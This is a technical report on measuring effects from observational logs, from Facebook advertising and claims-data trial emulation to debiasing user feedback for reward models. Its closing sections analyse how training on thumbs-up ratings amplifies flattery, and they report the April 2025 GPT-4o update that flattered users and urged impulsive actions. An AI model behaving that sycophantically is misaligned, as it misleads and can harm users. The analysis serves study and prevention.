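An analyst can use Facebook's records to compare people who saw an advert with people who did not. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes at least three ways that matter in which the two groups differ. People who spend more time online see more adverts and also buy more online. Facebook's system favours users it predicts will buy. Adverts also compete in auctions, so who sees an advert depends partly on what rival advertisers will pay for that user.

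Facebook also runs experiments for advertisers. It randomly assigns users to a test group, who may see the campaign, or a control group, who never do. When the campaign would have won the auction for someone in the control group, that person sees the runner-up's advert instead. The researchers used the control group to measure the campaign's true effect. They then tried to estimate the same effect without the control group, as an advertiser with no experiment would have to, by comparing people in the test group who had happened to see the advert with those who had not.

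The 2018 paper covers 15 US campaigns and 500 million user records. In half the campaigns, every method the researchers tried was wrong by a factor of about three. Most estimates were too high, though some were much too low.

Fifteen campaigns could have been an unlucky selection, so a larger study followed. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 experiments chosen to represent the large ones that advertisers run on Facebook in the United States. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent purchases and Facebook's own prediction of whether the user would respond. They tried two methods:

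- *Matching* estimates each user's probability of seeing the advert, sorts users into 100 bands by that probability, and compares those who saw it with those who did not within each band.
- *Double machine learning* adds a second model that predicts whether the user will buy, and combines the two predictions in a way that limits the damage from errors in either.

The results are in terms of lift, the proportional increase that the adverts caused among the people who saw them:

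$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{rate with the adverts} - \text{rate the same people would have had without them}}{\text{rate the same people would have had without them}}$$

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
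| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In a hypothetical campaign where 1.29% of the people who saw the advert visited the shop's page and 1.00% would have done so anyway, the true lift is 29%. An estimate of 83% implies that only 0.70% would have visited anyway, so it leaves out about three in ten of the people who would have visited without the advert.

Many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. The estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain in 75% of comparisons for double machine learning and 89% for matching. Both methods still came closer to the truth than a raw comparison of people who had and had not seen the advert in roughly four cases out of five. But even double machine learning removed 80% or more of the bias in only about 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome.

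Gordon and colleagues mainly blamed the data. To undo the selection, an analyst would need to know how likely the advert was to enter each auction, win it and then appear on the screen, but Facebook did not keep those details. It probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and the researchers doubted that any platform could justify the cost of storing them. The earlier paper had estimated that, for some campaigns, the missing data would need to explain more than all the recorded data combined.

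*Close Enough?* describes one exception that supports this diagnosis. Tunuguntla (2021) built a bidding system, recorded every bid request, and recovered the experimental result accurately from the log. Errors were also smaller, though still large, in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already dealt with the company, and when few people would have acted without the advert.

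Search advertising logs can mislead in the same way. Someone who clicks on an eBay search advert and then buys something might have gone to eBay anyway, but the log still shows a click followed by a purchase. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) tested eBay's search adverts in an experiment randomised across 210 media markets. Gordon and colleagues report that the experiment showed a company can spend its advertising budget very badly if it relies on non-experimental estimates.

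The data in these cases failed the fitness criterion for covariates, which a large number of fields is not enough to meet. A log with 5,000 facts about each user was inadequate because it lacked the few that determined who saw the advert. A developer of an assistant is better placed because it decides which model version and settings produce each answer. It can store that decision and the probability of each alternative, which is a tiny fraction of the data Facebook would have to keep.

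### Claims data that reproduced randomised trials

Insurance claims have the weaknesses the FDA describes, yet they have often given the right answer. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used three US claims databases to emulate 32 randomised trials. In effect, it judged whether the claims were fit for purpose before it ran any analysis. According to *Design differences explain variation in results*, it chose only trials that mattered for regulatory decisions and whose treatments, main outcome and entry criteria were recorded in the claims.

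The results of the imitations had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials, and agreement was better where the researchers could copy the trial's design closely. In a further analysis of 29 of the pairs, Heyard and colleagues found that three features of the trials accounted for much of the remaining disagreement:

- treatment began in hospital, where claims do not record individual drugs;
- patients had to stop some of their existing medicines when they joined, which seldom happens in ordinary care;
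- the drug took a long time to work, and routine records tend to miss late effects.

In May 2026, Wang, Tang and colleagues published a broader test, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*. They collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies, about half of them using claims. A pair counted as a close match if the comparison treatment and the outcome were both at least moderately faithful to the trial, one of them was good, and the trial had none of four awkward features, including the three above. The last column is the difference between the other two.

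| | All 106 pairs | 62 close matches | Other 44 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two results | 0.58 | 0.83 | |
| Difference no larger than chance would explain | 79% | 87% | 68% |

These figures include a correction from July 2026, which changed them only slightly.

On average, the imitations estimated a relative risk only 3% lower than the trials did, a difference that could be due to chance. But the average combines errors in opposite directions. Estimates were 11% lower than the trials' in studies that used claims data and 20% higher in studies of respiratory outcomes.

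The agreement rate also needs careful reading, because imprecise studies agree easily. The test divides the difference between the two results by its uncertainty:

$$Z = \frac{\log(\text{ratio in the imitation}) - \log(\text{ratio in the trial})}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{imitation}}^2 + SE_{\text{trial}}^2}}$$

The pair agrees if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. For example, a drug might cut the risk by 5% in the trial (a ratio of 0.95) and by 30% in the imitation (0.70). If both standard errors are 0.15, Z is −1.4 and the pair counts as agreeing, although a doctor would treat the two results very differently. If both standard errors are 0.05, Z is −4.3 and the pair disagrees.

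There are also reasons to think that imitations with no trial to check them against do worse than these. Researchers choose trials that look feasible to imitate, and because they often know the published result in advance, they may unintentionally prefer the analysis that reproduces it. Only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered plans. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* notes that RCT-DUPLICATE reduced the risk of this bias by including some trials that were still under way. The review had to exclude 446 studies because they imitated hypothetical trials, which left no real trial to compare them with. Most research of this type has therefore never been checked against a trial.

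### Why claims did better than advertising logs

The 79% agreement in medicine and the 25% agreement on Facebook measure different things. The typical Facebook experiment had about 7.3 million users, so even a small bias would have shown up as a disagreement. The size of the errors is a fairer comparison, and medicine did better by that measure. On Facebook, the median estimate from double machine learning was about three to five times the median experimental lift, while the medical imitations of trials were close to the trial results on average.

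The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference. In 71% of the medical pairs, the trial compared two active drugs and the imitation compared the same or similar drugs. Patients taking one heart drug tend to resemble patients taking another, because doctors have decided that both groups need treatment. People who see an advert differ from those who don't, partly because a system trained to find buyers chose who would see it.

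The two studies also selected their samples differently. RCT-DUPLICATE excluded trials that claims data could not reproduce, whereas the Facebook study covered large experiments of every kind. Few campaigns might have remained if the Facebook study had first excluded those whose selection process the log could not capture.

By this reasoning, a deployment log should be most reliable for comparing two model versions that answered similar requests from similar users in the same weeks, and least reliable when a personalised system chose the answers using information missing from the log. This remains an inference from other fields, because nobody seems to have tested it on assistants with anything close to 663 experiments.

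### How far to trust the precedents

The health spending and Google Flu Trends cases became famous because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often projects that reuse data fail. As with user feedback, the chance that someone publishes an account can depend on the outcome. If 50 of 1,000 such projects fail badly, and 40% of the failures but only 1% of the successes lead to a published account, a reader will find 20 failures and about 10 successes. The reader may then conclude that two projects in three fail, when the true figure is one in 20.

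The bias can also run the other way, because an error becomes known only if somebody can detect it. These errors could be detected because the CDC kept counting visits to doctors, and the patients' records included signs of illness as well as bills. Projects without an independent measure may have failed just as badly without anyone noticing.

The collections of 663 experiments and 106 pairs are better evidence of how often repurposed data misleads, but only in their own fields. Even the Facebook study includes only advertisers who chose to experiment. None of these cases provides a failure rate that a developer could apply to reward models. They are more useful for showing how errors arise, and several of the mechanisms do not depend on the field.

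The most transferable lesson is that a model can predict its signal very well and still be wrong about what matters. Cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients, and the predictions of Meta's hearts model had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users actually gave hearts. A developer should also expect a change in the product to change the meaning of its data, as probably happened at Google. Adding an imperfect log to a better but scarcer source can still improve results. The flu estimates were most accurate when they used both sources, and the same was true, by a small margin, of the reward models for BlenderBot 3.

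The reassuring results from medicine transfer less well to reward models. A trial estimates one drug's average effect on thousands of people, and a study that imitates the trial with repurposed data succeeds if it gets that average right. Getting an average right is not enough for a reward model, which has to rank answers.

The failures may understate the danger for reward models. An advertiser that overestimates its lift wastes money, but believing the estimate does not make the error grow. A reward model's errors can grow once a policy learns to exploit them.

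Developers can experiment on their own products, but an experiment that measures only user reactions can miss the problem, as with hearts at Meta. Google Flu Trends could be checked every week against an outside count. A developer that relies on reactions alone has no such check until it measures the quality of the answers in some other way.

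## Correcting the data with reweighting, random assignment and direct questions

Measuring quality separately takes time and money, so a developer may first try to correct the log by calculation. This requires figures on users' clicking habits, which a log rarely contains. Random assignment and direct questions need fewer assumptions but require new data.

### Weighting ratings by how rarely users leave them

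*Inverse-propensity weighting* makes each rating stand in for users who felt the same way but did not rate. If one satisfied user in 100 presses thumbs-up, each thumbs-up counts as 100 satisfied users. Let Q be 1 if an answer met the user's need, R be 1 if the user rated it, and e be the feedback propensity, Pr(R=1 | Q, x, y). Averaging over all answers, rated or not, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R\,Q}{e}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Q \cdot \Pr(R{=}1 \mid Q,x,y)}{e}\right] = \mathbb{E}[Q]$$

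The weighted ratings therefore recover true satisfaction if e is correct and above zero for every kind of answer, and if users' ratings match Q. To train a reward model this way, the developer multiplies each rated answer's loss by 1/e.

The method works on the earlier example, in which type A satisfied 80% of users and type B satisfied 60%, but B had better ratings. The last column shows the result if the developer gets one propensity wrong.

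| | Type A | Type B | Type B, wrong propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-ups | 80 | 240 | 240 |
| Propensity of satisfied users | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Estimated satisfied users | 8,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Thumbs-downs | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Propensity of dissatisfied users | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Estimated dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated satisfaction | 80% | 60% | 86% |

A developer could easily make this mistake by measuring how often users click for type A and applying those rates to all answers. B would then appear better than A again. In this case the developer could spot the error by adding up the estimates, which imply 28,000 users when only 10,000 saw the answers. But other wrong propensities could pass this check. For type B, propensities of 3% for satisfied users and 10% for dissatisfied users would imply 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users, which matches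 the total and puts B's satisfaction at 80%, the same as A's.

Many analysts estimate the propensity from the prompt and the answer alone, which does not help here because it ignores whether the user was satisfied. Users rated 1.8% of type A answers and 4.4% of type B answers. Within each type, positive and negative ratings would get the same weight, so the positive share would stay at 44% for A and 55% for B. These weights correct for some subjects drawing more ratings than others, but not for satisfied and dissatisfied users leaving ratings at different rates.

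### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can combine the weights with a model g that predicts satisfaction for every answer, rated or not. *Doubly robust estimation* starts from the predictions and uses the weighted ratings to correct their errors:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\, g(x_i,y_i) + \frac{R_i}{e_i}\big(Q_i - g(x_i,y_i)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model predicts 70% satisfaction for 10,000 answers when the truth is 80%. The developer has verdicts on a random 5%, or 500 answers, and 400 of these satisfied the user, 50 more than the 350 predicted. Dividing 50 by the propensity, 0.05, gives 1,000 more satisfied users, which raises the estimate to 80%. If the model had predicted 80%, the correction would have been zero on average even with the wrong propensity. The estimate is therefore right if either the model or the propensities are right. With a log of volunteered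 ratings, both may be wrong, because a model fitted to those ratings inherits their selection bias.

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, used both methods to train a language model directly on texts to which readers had given a numerical response. To estimate how readers would respond to a new model, they reweighted responses from an experiment that had assigned texts at random:

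$$\text{estimated response} = \text{average of } w\,Y, \qquad w = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(X)}{P_{\text{exp}}(X)}$$

Here Y is a reader's response to text X, w is the text's weight, P_exp is the probability that the experiment showed X, and P_new is the probability that the new model would write it. A text that the new model would write twice as often as the experiment showed it counts twice. Their doubly robust version adds a prediction model, which can be trained on a larger, confounded dataset because the experimental data correct its errors.

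They tested the methods on a small Llama 2 model, using social media comments that readers had marked as hateful or not and arguments for US support of Hong Kong's protesters. GPT-4 judged the results. The doubly robust version significantly beat the prediction model alone on the comments, and plain weighting significantly beat it on the Hong Kong texts. The researchers then reversed every response in the prediction model's training data to simulate hostile readers flooding the log. Training on predictions alone became significantly worse, but doubly robust training did not.

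These results are encouraging but limited. Human judges agreed poorly with one another on the Hong Kong texts (kappa 0.17) and only slightly better with GPT-4. The weights can also become very large for long answers. If a new policy makes each word of a 200-word answer 5% more likely, the whole answer gets a weight of about 17,000, so a few records can dominate the estimate. Lin and colleagues' proof requires that the experiment could have shown any text the new model might write. They expect this to hold in practice, but if training moves a policy far from the logged one, many of its answers will have no close match in the data.

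### ImplicitRM

Since a log rarely includes propensities, some researchers try to learn them from the log itself. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, starts from their equation Y = Y\* · T, in which a reaction requires both satisfaction (Y\*) and action (T). Every record then belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Satisfied (Y\*) | Acts (T) | Recorded reaction (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
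| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A record with a reaction must be in the top group, but one without could be in any of the other three. ImplicitRM uses two estimators, small networks that share a frozen language model. One predicts the probability p that the user is satisfied, and the other predicts the probability t that the user acts. Each round of training has three steps:

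1. Both estimators make predictions for a batch of records.
2. The method divides each record without a reaction among the three possible groups. The share that goes to "positive and passive", for example, is

$$\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

3. It treats these shares as labels and updates both estimators. The satisfaction estimator learns from the combined share of the two positive groups, and the action estimator from that of the two active groups.

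The satisfaction estimator becomes the reward model. Wang and colleagues prove that its loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss one would calculate from users' true preferences. The proof assumes that the group shares are already correct and does not show that training will find them. To know the correct shares, a developer would need to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is what the method is supposed to find out.

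The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets labeled by annotators or AI models. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every missing reaction as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
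| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The corrected reward models also helped in training. One policy scored 93% on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% when trained with the uncorrected reward model.

But the researchers simulated the user feedback in these tests by hiding labels in the annotated datasets. They apparently hid positive labels at random, so every satisfied user had the same chance of reacting, whatever the answer. This leaves out the main problem in real logs, where satisfied users react more often to some kinds of answer than to others.

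When the chance is the same for every answer, even an uncorrected model can rank answers correctly. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that the model's predictions are then the true probabilities multiplied by a constant. R² penalises predictions that are all too low, even if they put the answers in the right order, so part of the improvement in the table may come from correcting the overall level. The better HarmBench score suggests some practical benefit, but not that the method can correct uneven clicking habits.

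The simulation also included a lot of feedback. In the runs that varied the amount, at least 10% of satisfied users reacted, whereas hearts appeared on about 0.1% of messages at Meta. ImplicitRM also assumes that every reaction reflects real satisfaction, so it would count a heart on a premature farewell as real satisfaction. Wang and colleagues leave mistaken reactions to later work.

### One observed rate, many explanations

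Suppose 2% of answers of some kind draw a thumbs-up. Perhaps 80% of users are satisfied and 2.5% of them click, or perhaps 20% are satisfied and 10% of them click:

$$0.80 \times 0.025 = 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.02$$

No number of further records can show which is true, because both explanations predict the same log. This is the *identification problem*.

Repeating ImplicitRM's three steps can't determine which explanation is right. If its estimators start from the first explanation, it counts each answer without a reaction as 80% positive. Including the 2% of answers that drew a reaction, average satisfaction is then 80%, the same as the starting guess. If the estimators start from the second explanation, it counts each answer without a reaction as 18% positive, and the average is 20%, again the same as the starting guess. In practice the estimators also learn from other kinds of answer, so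 the result depends on how the networks generalise and where training begins.

Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, call separating the two probabilities "clearly impossible in general". It becomes possible if both follow a logistic function, but the analyst still doesn't know which of the two curves describes satisfaction and which describes clicking. To tell them apart, the researchers assume that the satisfaction curve has the larger coefficients in total, though users have no reason to behave that way.

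Another possible assumption is that satisfied users are more likely to react when an answer is more clearly good. Bekker and Davis show that the observed rates then rank answers correctly. But in the example of types A and B, satisfied users clicked four times as often on the type that satisfied fewer people, so the assumption would give the wrong ranking.

Some logs contain comparisons that help separate users' satisfaction from their readiness to give feedback. In web search, a click depends on whether a result is relevant and whether the user notices it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, work out when a log can separate the two, assuming that the chance of being noticed depends only on circumstances such as position. Suppose that an assistant's coding answers draw thumbs-ups 2% of the time on phones and 4% on desktops, and that the satisfaction rate is the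 same on both. Satisfied desktop users must then be twice as likely to press the button. If letters appear only on desktops and draw thumbs-ups 3% of the time, the developer can estimate that they would draw 1.5% on phones, and conclude that the satisfaction rate for letters is three-quarters of the rate for coding answers.

If recipes appear only in a voice interface, the developer can't compare them with anything else. Chen and colleagues prove that relevance can be recovered, up to a constant multiplier, only when shared items link all the settings, directly or through a chain. Where a link is missing, they propose showing an item in a second setting, and they give a method for choosing swaps that need few extra clicks. These swaps won't help if the kind of answer changes how readily people click, as it does for A and B.

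### CausalRM and known confounders

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) address mistaken feedback as well as missing feedback. Their method models how errors enter the labels and adjusts the loss to offset them. It then reweights each example by the probability that a user gives feedback on that answer. They report that using this reward model led to gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, both tests of safety.

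The method corrects for two of the important errors, but it needs error rates and propensities that are close to correct. If the propensity depended only on the prompt and answer, the positive share of A's ratings would again stay at 44%. The trained policies improved on safety tests, but this is limited evidence that the method recovers what users of a real product think.

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* proposes DeconfoundLM, which addresses confounding by removing the effect of known confounders from the reward. In simulations, it scored over 16% higher than methods based on a rival assumption. A developer could use it to adjust for subscription tier, for example, but not for a user's mood if the log contains no sign of it.

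### Assigning answers at random

A developer that controls which answer each user sees can remove this kind of confounding by choosing at random among model versions, styles or candidate answers and recording the probability of each choice. These probabilities can differ between options and between users.

Suppose that an assistant gives long answers to 90% of experts and 10% of beginners, choosing at random within each group. Long answers satisfy 80% of experts and 40% of beginners. With 1,000 users in each group, 900 experts and 100 beginners get long answers, and 760 of these 1,000 people are satisfied. The raw figure of 76% is too high for the whole population. Weighting by the stored probabilities corrects it:

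$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\left(\frac{720}{0.9} + \frac{40}{0.1}\right) = 60\%$$

The developer can keep tailoring answers to users and still recover the average effect, provided that every group sometimes sees each kind of answer.

Random assignment also has drawbacks. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* notes that controlled experiments are often expensive and raise engineering, logistical and ethical difficulties. If 5% of a million answers come from a version with a satisfaction rate ten percentage points lower, 5,000 fewer answers will satisfy users. A developer can limit the harm by randomising only among answers that have passed safety checks, but then cannot measure how users would react to the rest.

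Random assignment also leaves clicking habits unchanged, so the thumbs ratings would still have favoured type B over type A.

### Asking about a random sample of answers

A developer can reduce the bias in who rates by choosing answers at random and asking the users who received them for a rating. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has a survey that works partly like this. A setting controls the probability that it appears, and users can turn it off. Because that probability can differ between users, anyone who analyses such a survey needs to record it with each reply. The results also leave out everyone who turned the survey off.

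Asking for feedback at random makes the sample of requests representative, but the replies may not be. Suppose a developer asks users about 2,000 answers and gets 600 replies, of which 420 (70%) are positive. The true satisfaction rate would be 21% if none of the other 1,400 users were satisfied, and 91% if all of them were. The width of this range, 70 points, equals the share of people who did not reply, so asking more people does not narrow it unless the response rate rises. With a 90% response rate and the same share of positive replies, the range would be 63% to 73%.

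High response rates are possible in small groups. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which eleven people used an AI system to analyse genetic data and were expected to give feedback after each analysis. They submitted 96 reports over 111 conversations, a rate of 86%. The share of analyses that received feedback may have been higher, because one analysis could span several conversations. But eleven committed participants can't represent a product's whole user base.

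Frequent requests also annoy people. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) reports that users often find automatic requests disturbing, while passive feedback buttons draw fewer responses and may attract mostly very positive or very negative ones. It recommends keeping in-product forms short. A reasonable compromise is to ask one question about one answer and limit how often each person sees it.

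The developer must choose whom to survey when the answer appears, rather than later from the people still using the product. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which a survey of active users finds 68% satisfaction when the true rate is 60%, because dissatisfied users are more likely to have left. This would happen if, in a group of 100, all 60 satisfied users stayed and 12 of the 40 dissatisfied users left, since 60 of the remaining 88 would be satisfied.

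A second, smaller survey can reduce the bias from people who don't reply. Suppose that the developer picks 100 of the 1,400 silent users at random, contacts them by another route and offers payment. If all of them reply and half were satisfied, the overall estimate is

$$0.30 \times 70\% + 0.70 \times 50\% = 56\%$$

The margin of error is about 7 points, but the original figure of 70% would have been 14 points too high. Even if every user responded, they would not report errors they had failed to notice, and they could still prefer flattery.

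### Calibrating the log with expert labels

If experts review a random sample of answers, the developer can measure how often users approve of good and bad answers of each kind. With h and f for these two rates and p for the overall approval rate, the share of answers that meet the need is

$$q = \frac{p-f}{h-f}$$

In the earlier example of people asking about their plans, agreeing answers had p = 82.5%, h = 95% and f = 70%, which gives the correct q of 50%. Correcting answers had p = 62%, h = 80% and f = 20%, which gives 70%. The calculation ranks correcting answers above agreeing ones, which is the right order, although the raw approval rates favoured agreement.

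But this correction is sensitive to small errors when users approve of good and bad answers at similar rates. If the developer estimates f for agreeing answers from 200 bad ones, the margin of error is about 6 points, and the estimate of q could be anywhere from 34% to 60%. When h equals f, as for the warm answers in the example about hearts, the formula divides by zero, and no correction can recover information about quality from users' reactions.

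To estimate the average quality of one kind of answer, the developer would do better to count the good answers in the experts' sample, since 400 labels give a margin of error of about 5 points. Calibration is more useful when the developer can apply the same h and f to many finer comparisons, such as between short and long agreeing answers. That requires users' habits to be the same for both.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, let the error rates vary from answer to answer. They note that an analyst generally can't determine such rates from noisy feedback alone, so they use a small set of clean labels. A network guesses, for each record, the chance μ that a good answer has a negative label and the chance ν that a bad one has a positive label. The method uses these rates to estimate the true labels, then adjusts the rates until the answers and their estimated labels resemble the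 clean set as closely as possible. Finally, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss. For a positive label, this is

$$\tilde\ell(1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1) - \mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

where ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the ordinary losses for a good and a bad answer. A similar formula applies to negative labels. If the rates are right, the errors cancel on average, but rare reactions make the cancellation very unstable. When only 1% of satisfied users click and nobody else does, μ is 0.99 and ν is 0. The loss for each click is then 100 times ℓ(1) minus 99 times ℓ(0), so a few stray clicks can swing the training.

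When clean labels made up 5% of the training data, the method raised R² from −0.19 to 0.34 on HelpSteer, from 0.38 to 0.48 on UltraFeedback and from 0.65 to 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF. When the researchers used one error rate for all answers, R² reached only 0.10, 0.42 and 0.69. These results support measuring error rates separately for different kinds of answer.

These tests also used simulated errors. The researchers trained a reward model on the clean data, then flipped labels at random, with probabilities based on its predictions. Real users' errors may follow other patterns, such as giving hearts to goodbye messages. ImplicitRM, CausalRM and CleanRM share several authors, and two of them were tested on the same three datasets, so their results are not independent confirmation.

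Even the labels used as the truth contain errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to flag suspicious labels and estimated error rates of 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, and 39% and 48% for two other popular datasets. Such software may also flag honest disagreement, but the estimates are a reason to have two experts label part of any clean set.

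### Sample sizes and costs

Suppose a developer assigns two versions at random and wants to detect a difference of five percentage points, such as 65% against 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, the number of verdicts it needs for each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{d^2}$$

where q̄ is the average of the two rates and d the difference. That comes to about 1,400. The table assumes that users volunteer ratings for 0.6% of answers, as in the study by Nam and colleagues, that 30% of people reply to a request and that an expert takes ten minutes per answer.

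| Source of verdicts | Needed for each version | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered thumbs ratings | About 230,000 answers | Uneven clicking habits, and ratings that reflect something other than quality |
| Requests after random answers | About 4,700 requests | Differences between people who reply and people who don't, and errors that users miss |
| Expert review of random answers | About 1,400 answers, or 230 hours | Experts' misunderstandings of what the user wanted |

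Detecting a two-point difference would take about six times as many verdicts. A developer that wants the same precision for each of ten kinds of prompt needs ten times as many, which is why few could afford to replace the log entirely with expert review.

The log can make the experts' work go further. The developer trains a reward model on the log, scores a large number of answers from each version and has experts label a small random sample of them. It then applies the doubly robust formula, using the known probability that an answer entered the experts' sample. The estimate remains right on average even if the log is badly biased, because the experts measure the reward model's error in each version. If the scores have a correlation of ρ with the experts' verdicts and the developer scales them to fit, the number of labels it needs falls to

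$$n_{\text{with log}} \approx (1-\rho^2)\, n$$

It needs 1,050 labels per version instead of 1,400 when the correlation is 0.5, and about 500 when the correlation is 0.8. This reduction can shrink as training changes the policy.

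## Training on the reward and testing the model before release

Even a carefully corrected reward model contains errors. An error of two percentage points in a report on user satisfaction stays at two points, but training can amplify errors because the policy moves towards the answers that the reward model overrates. The next log then records users' reactions to more of those answers.

### How repeated training enlarges an error

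The policy that maximises the training objective, including the penalty for drifting from the earlier model π₀, has an exact formula:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores Δr higher than another, full training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e raised to Δr/β.

Suppose plain answers satisfy 60% of users and get a thumbs-up from 60%, while flattering answers satisfy only 50% but get a thumbs-up from 70%. Initially, a tenth of the policy's answers are flattering. The developer uses the thumbs-up rate as the reward, with β = 0.1, so each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by e (about 2.7). After each round, the developer collects a new log and trains again from the new model.

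| Rounds of training | Flattering answers | Thumbs-up rate | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 61% | 59% |
| 1 | 23% | 62% | 58% |
| 2 | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 67% | 53% |
| 4 | 86% | 69% | 51% |

The thumbs-up rate overstated satisfaction by 2 points at the start and by 17 after four rounds. The penalty limits drift in each round but not total drift, because each round measures drift from the previous round's model. If the developer always measured drift from the original model, flattery would stay at 23%.

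Retraining on fresh logs corrects some of a reward model's errors and reinforces others. If the model wrongly predicts that users will like flattery, the new log will contain fewer thumbs-ups than it predicted, and retraining will lower the scores it gives to flattery. But if users do press thumbs-up for flattery, retraining on each new log will reinforce the mistake of rewarding it, as new hearts would have done at Meta.

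A loop can also run through a developer's own training data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as elsewhere, but the habit also spread to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins became more common again. This reward did not come from user feedback, and its fault was easier to count than flattery, which can't be found by searching for a single word.

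### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI usually tested small changes to its training separately and then combined them in one update. The April update changed the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new version did well in offline tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Judging by their reactions, users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but the company had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease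 and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. After seeing how the model behaved, the company changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

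### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI knew what it had changed and what its tests had found, but it was less sure why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed when combined with the others. It believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

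Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

$$0.4\,(1-w) - w$$

If each of two changes raises w by 0.15, either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.19, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. To separate the effects of feedback, memory and fresher data, OpenAI could have trained eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measured sycophancy in all of them. Neither account reports such a comparison.

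Later reporting was more definite about the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that OpenAI's teams blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. They also reported that the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic, so the thumbs signal added in April can't explain all of the sycophancy.

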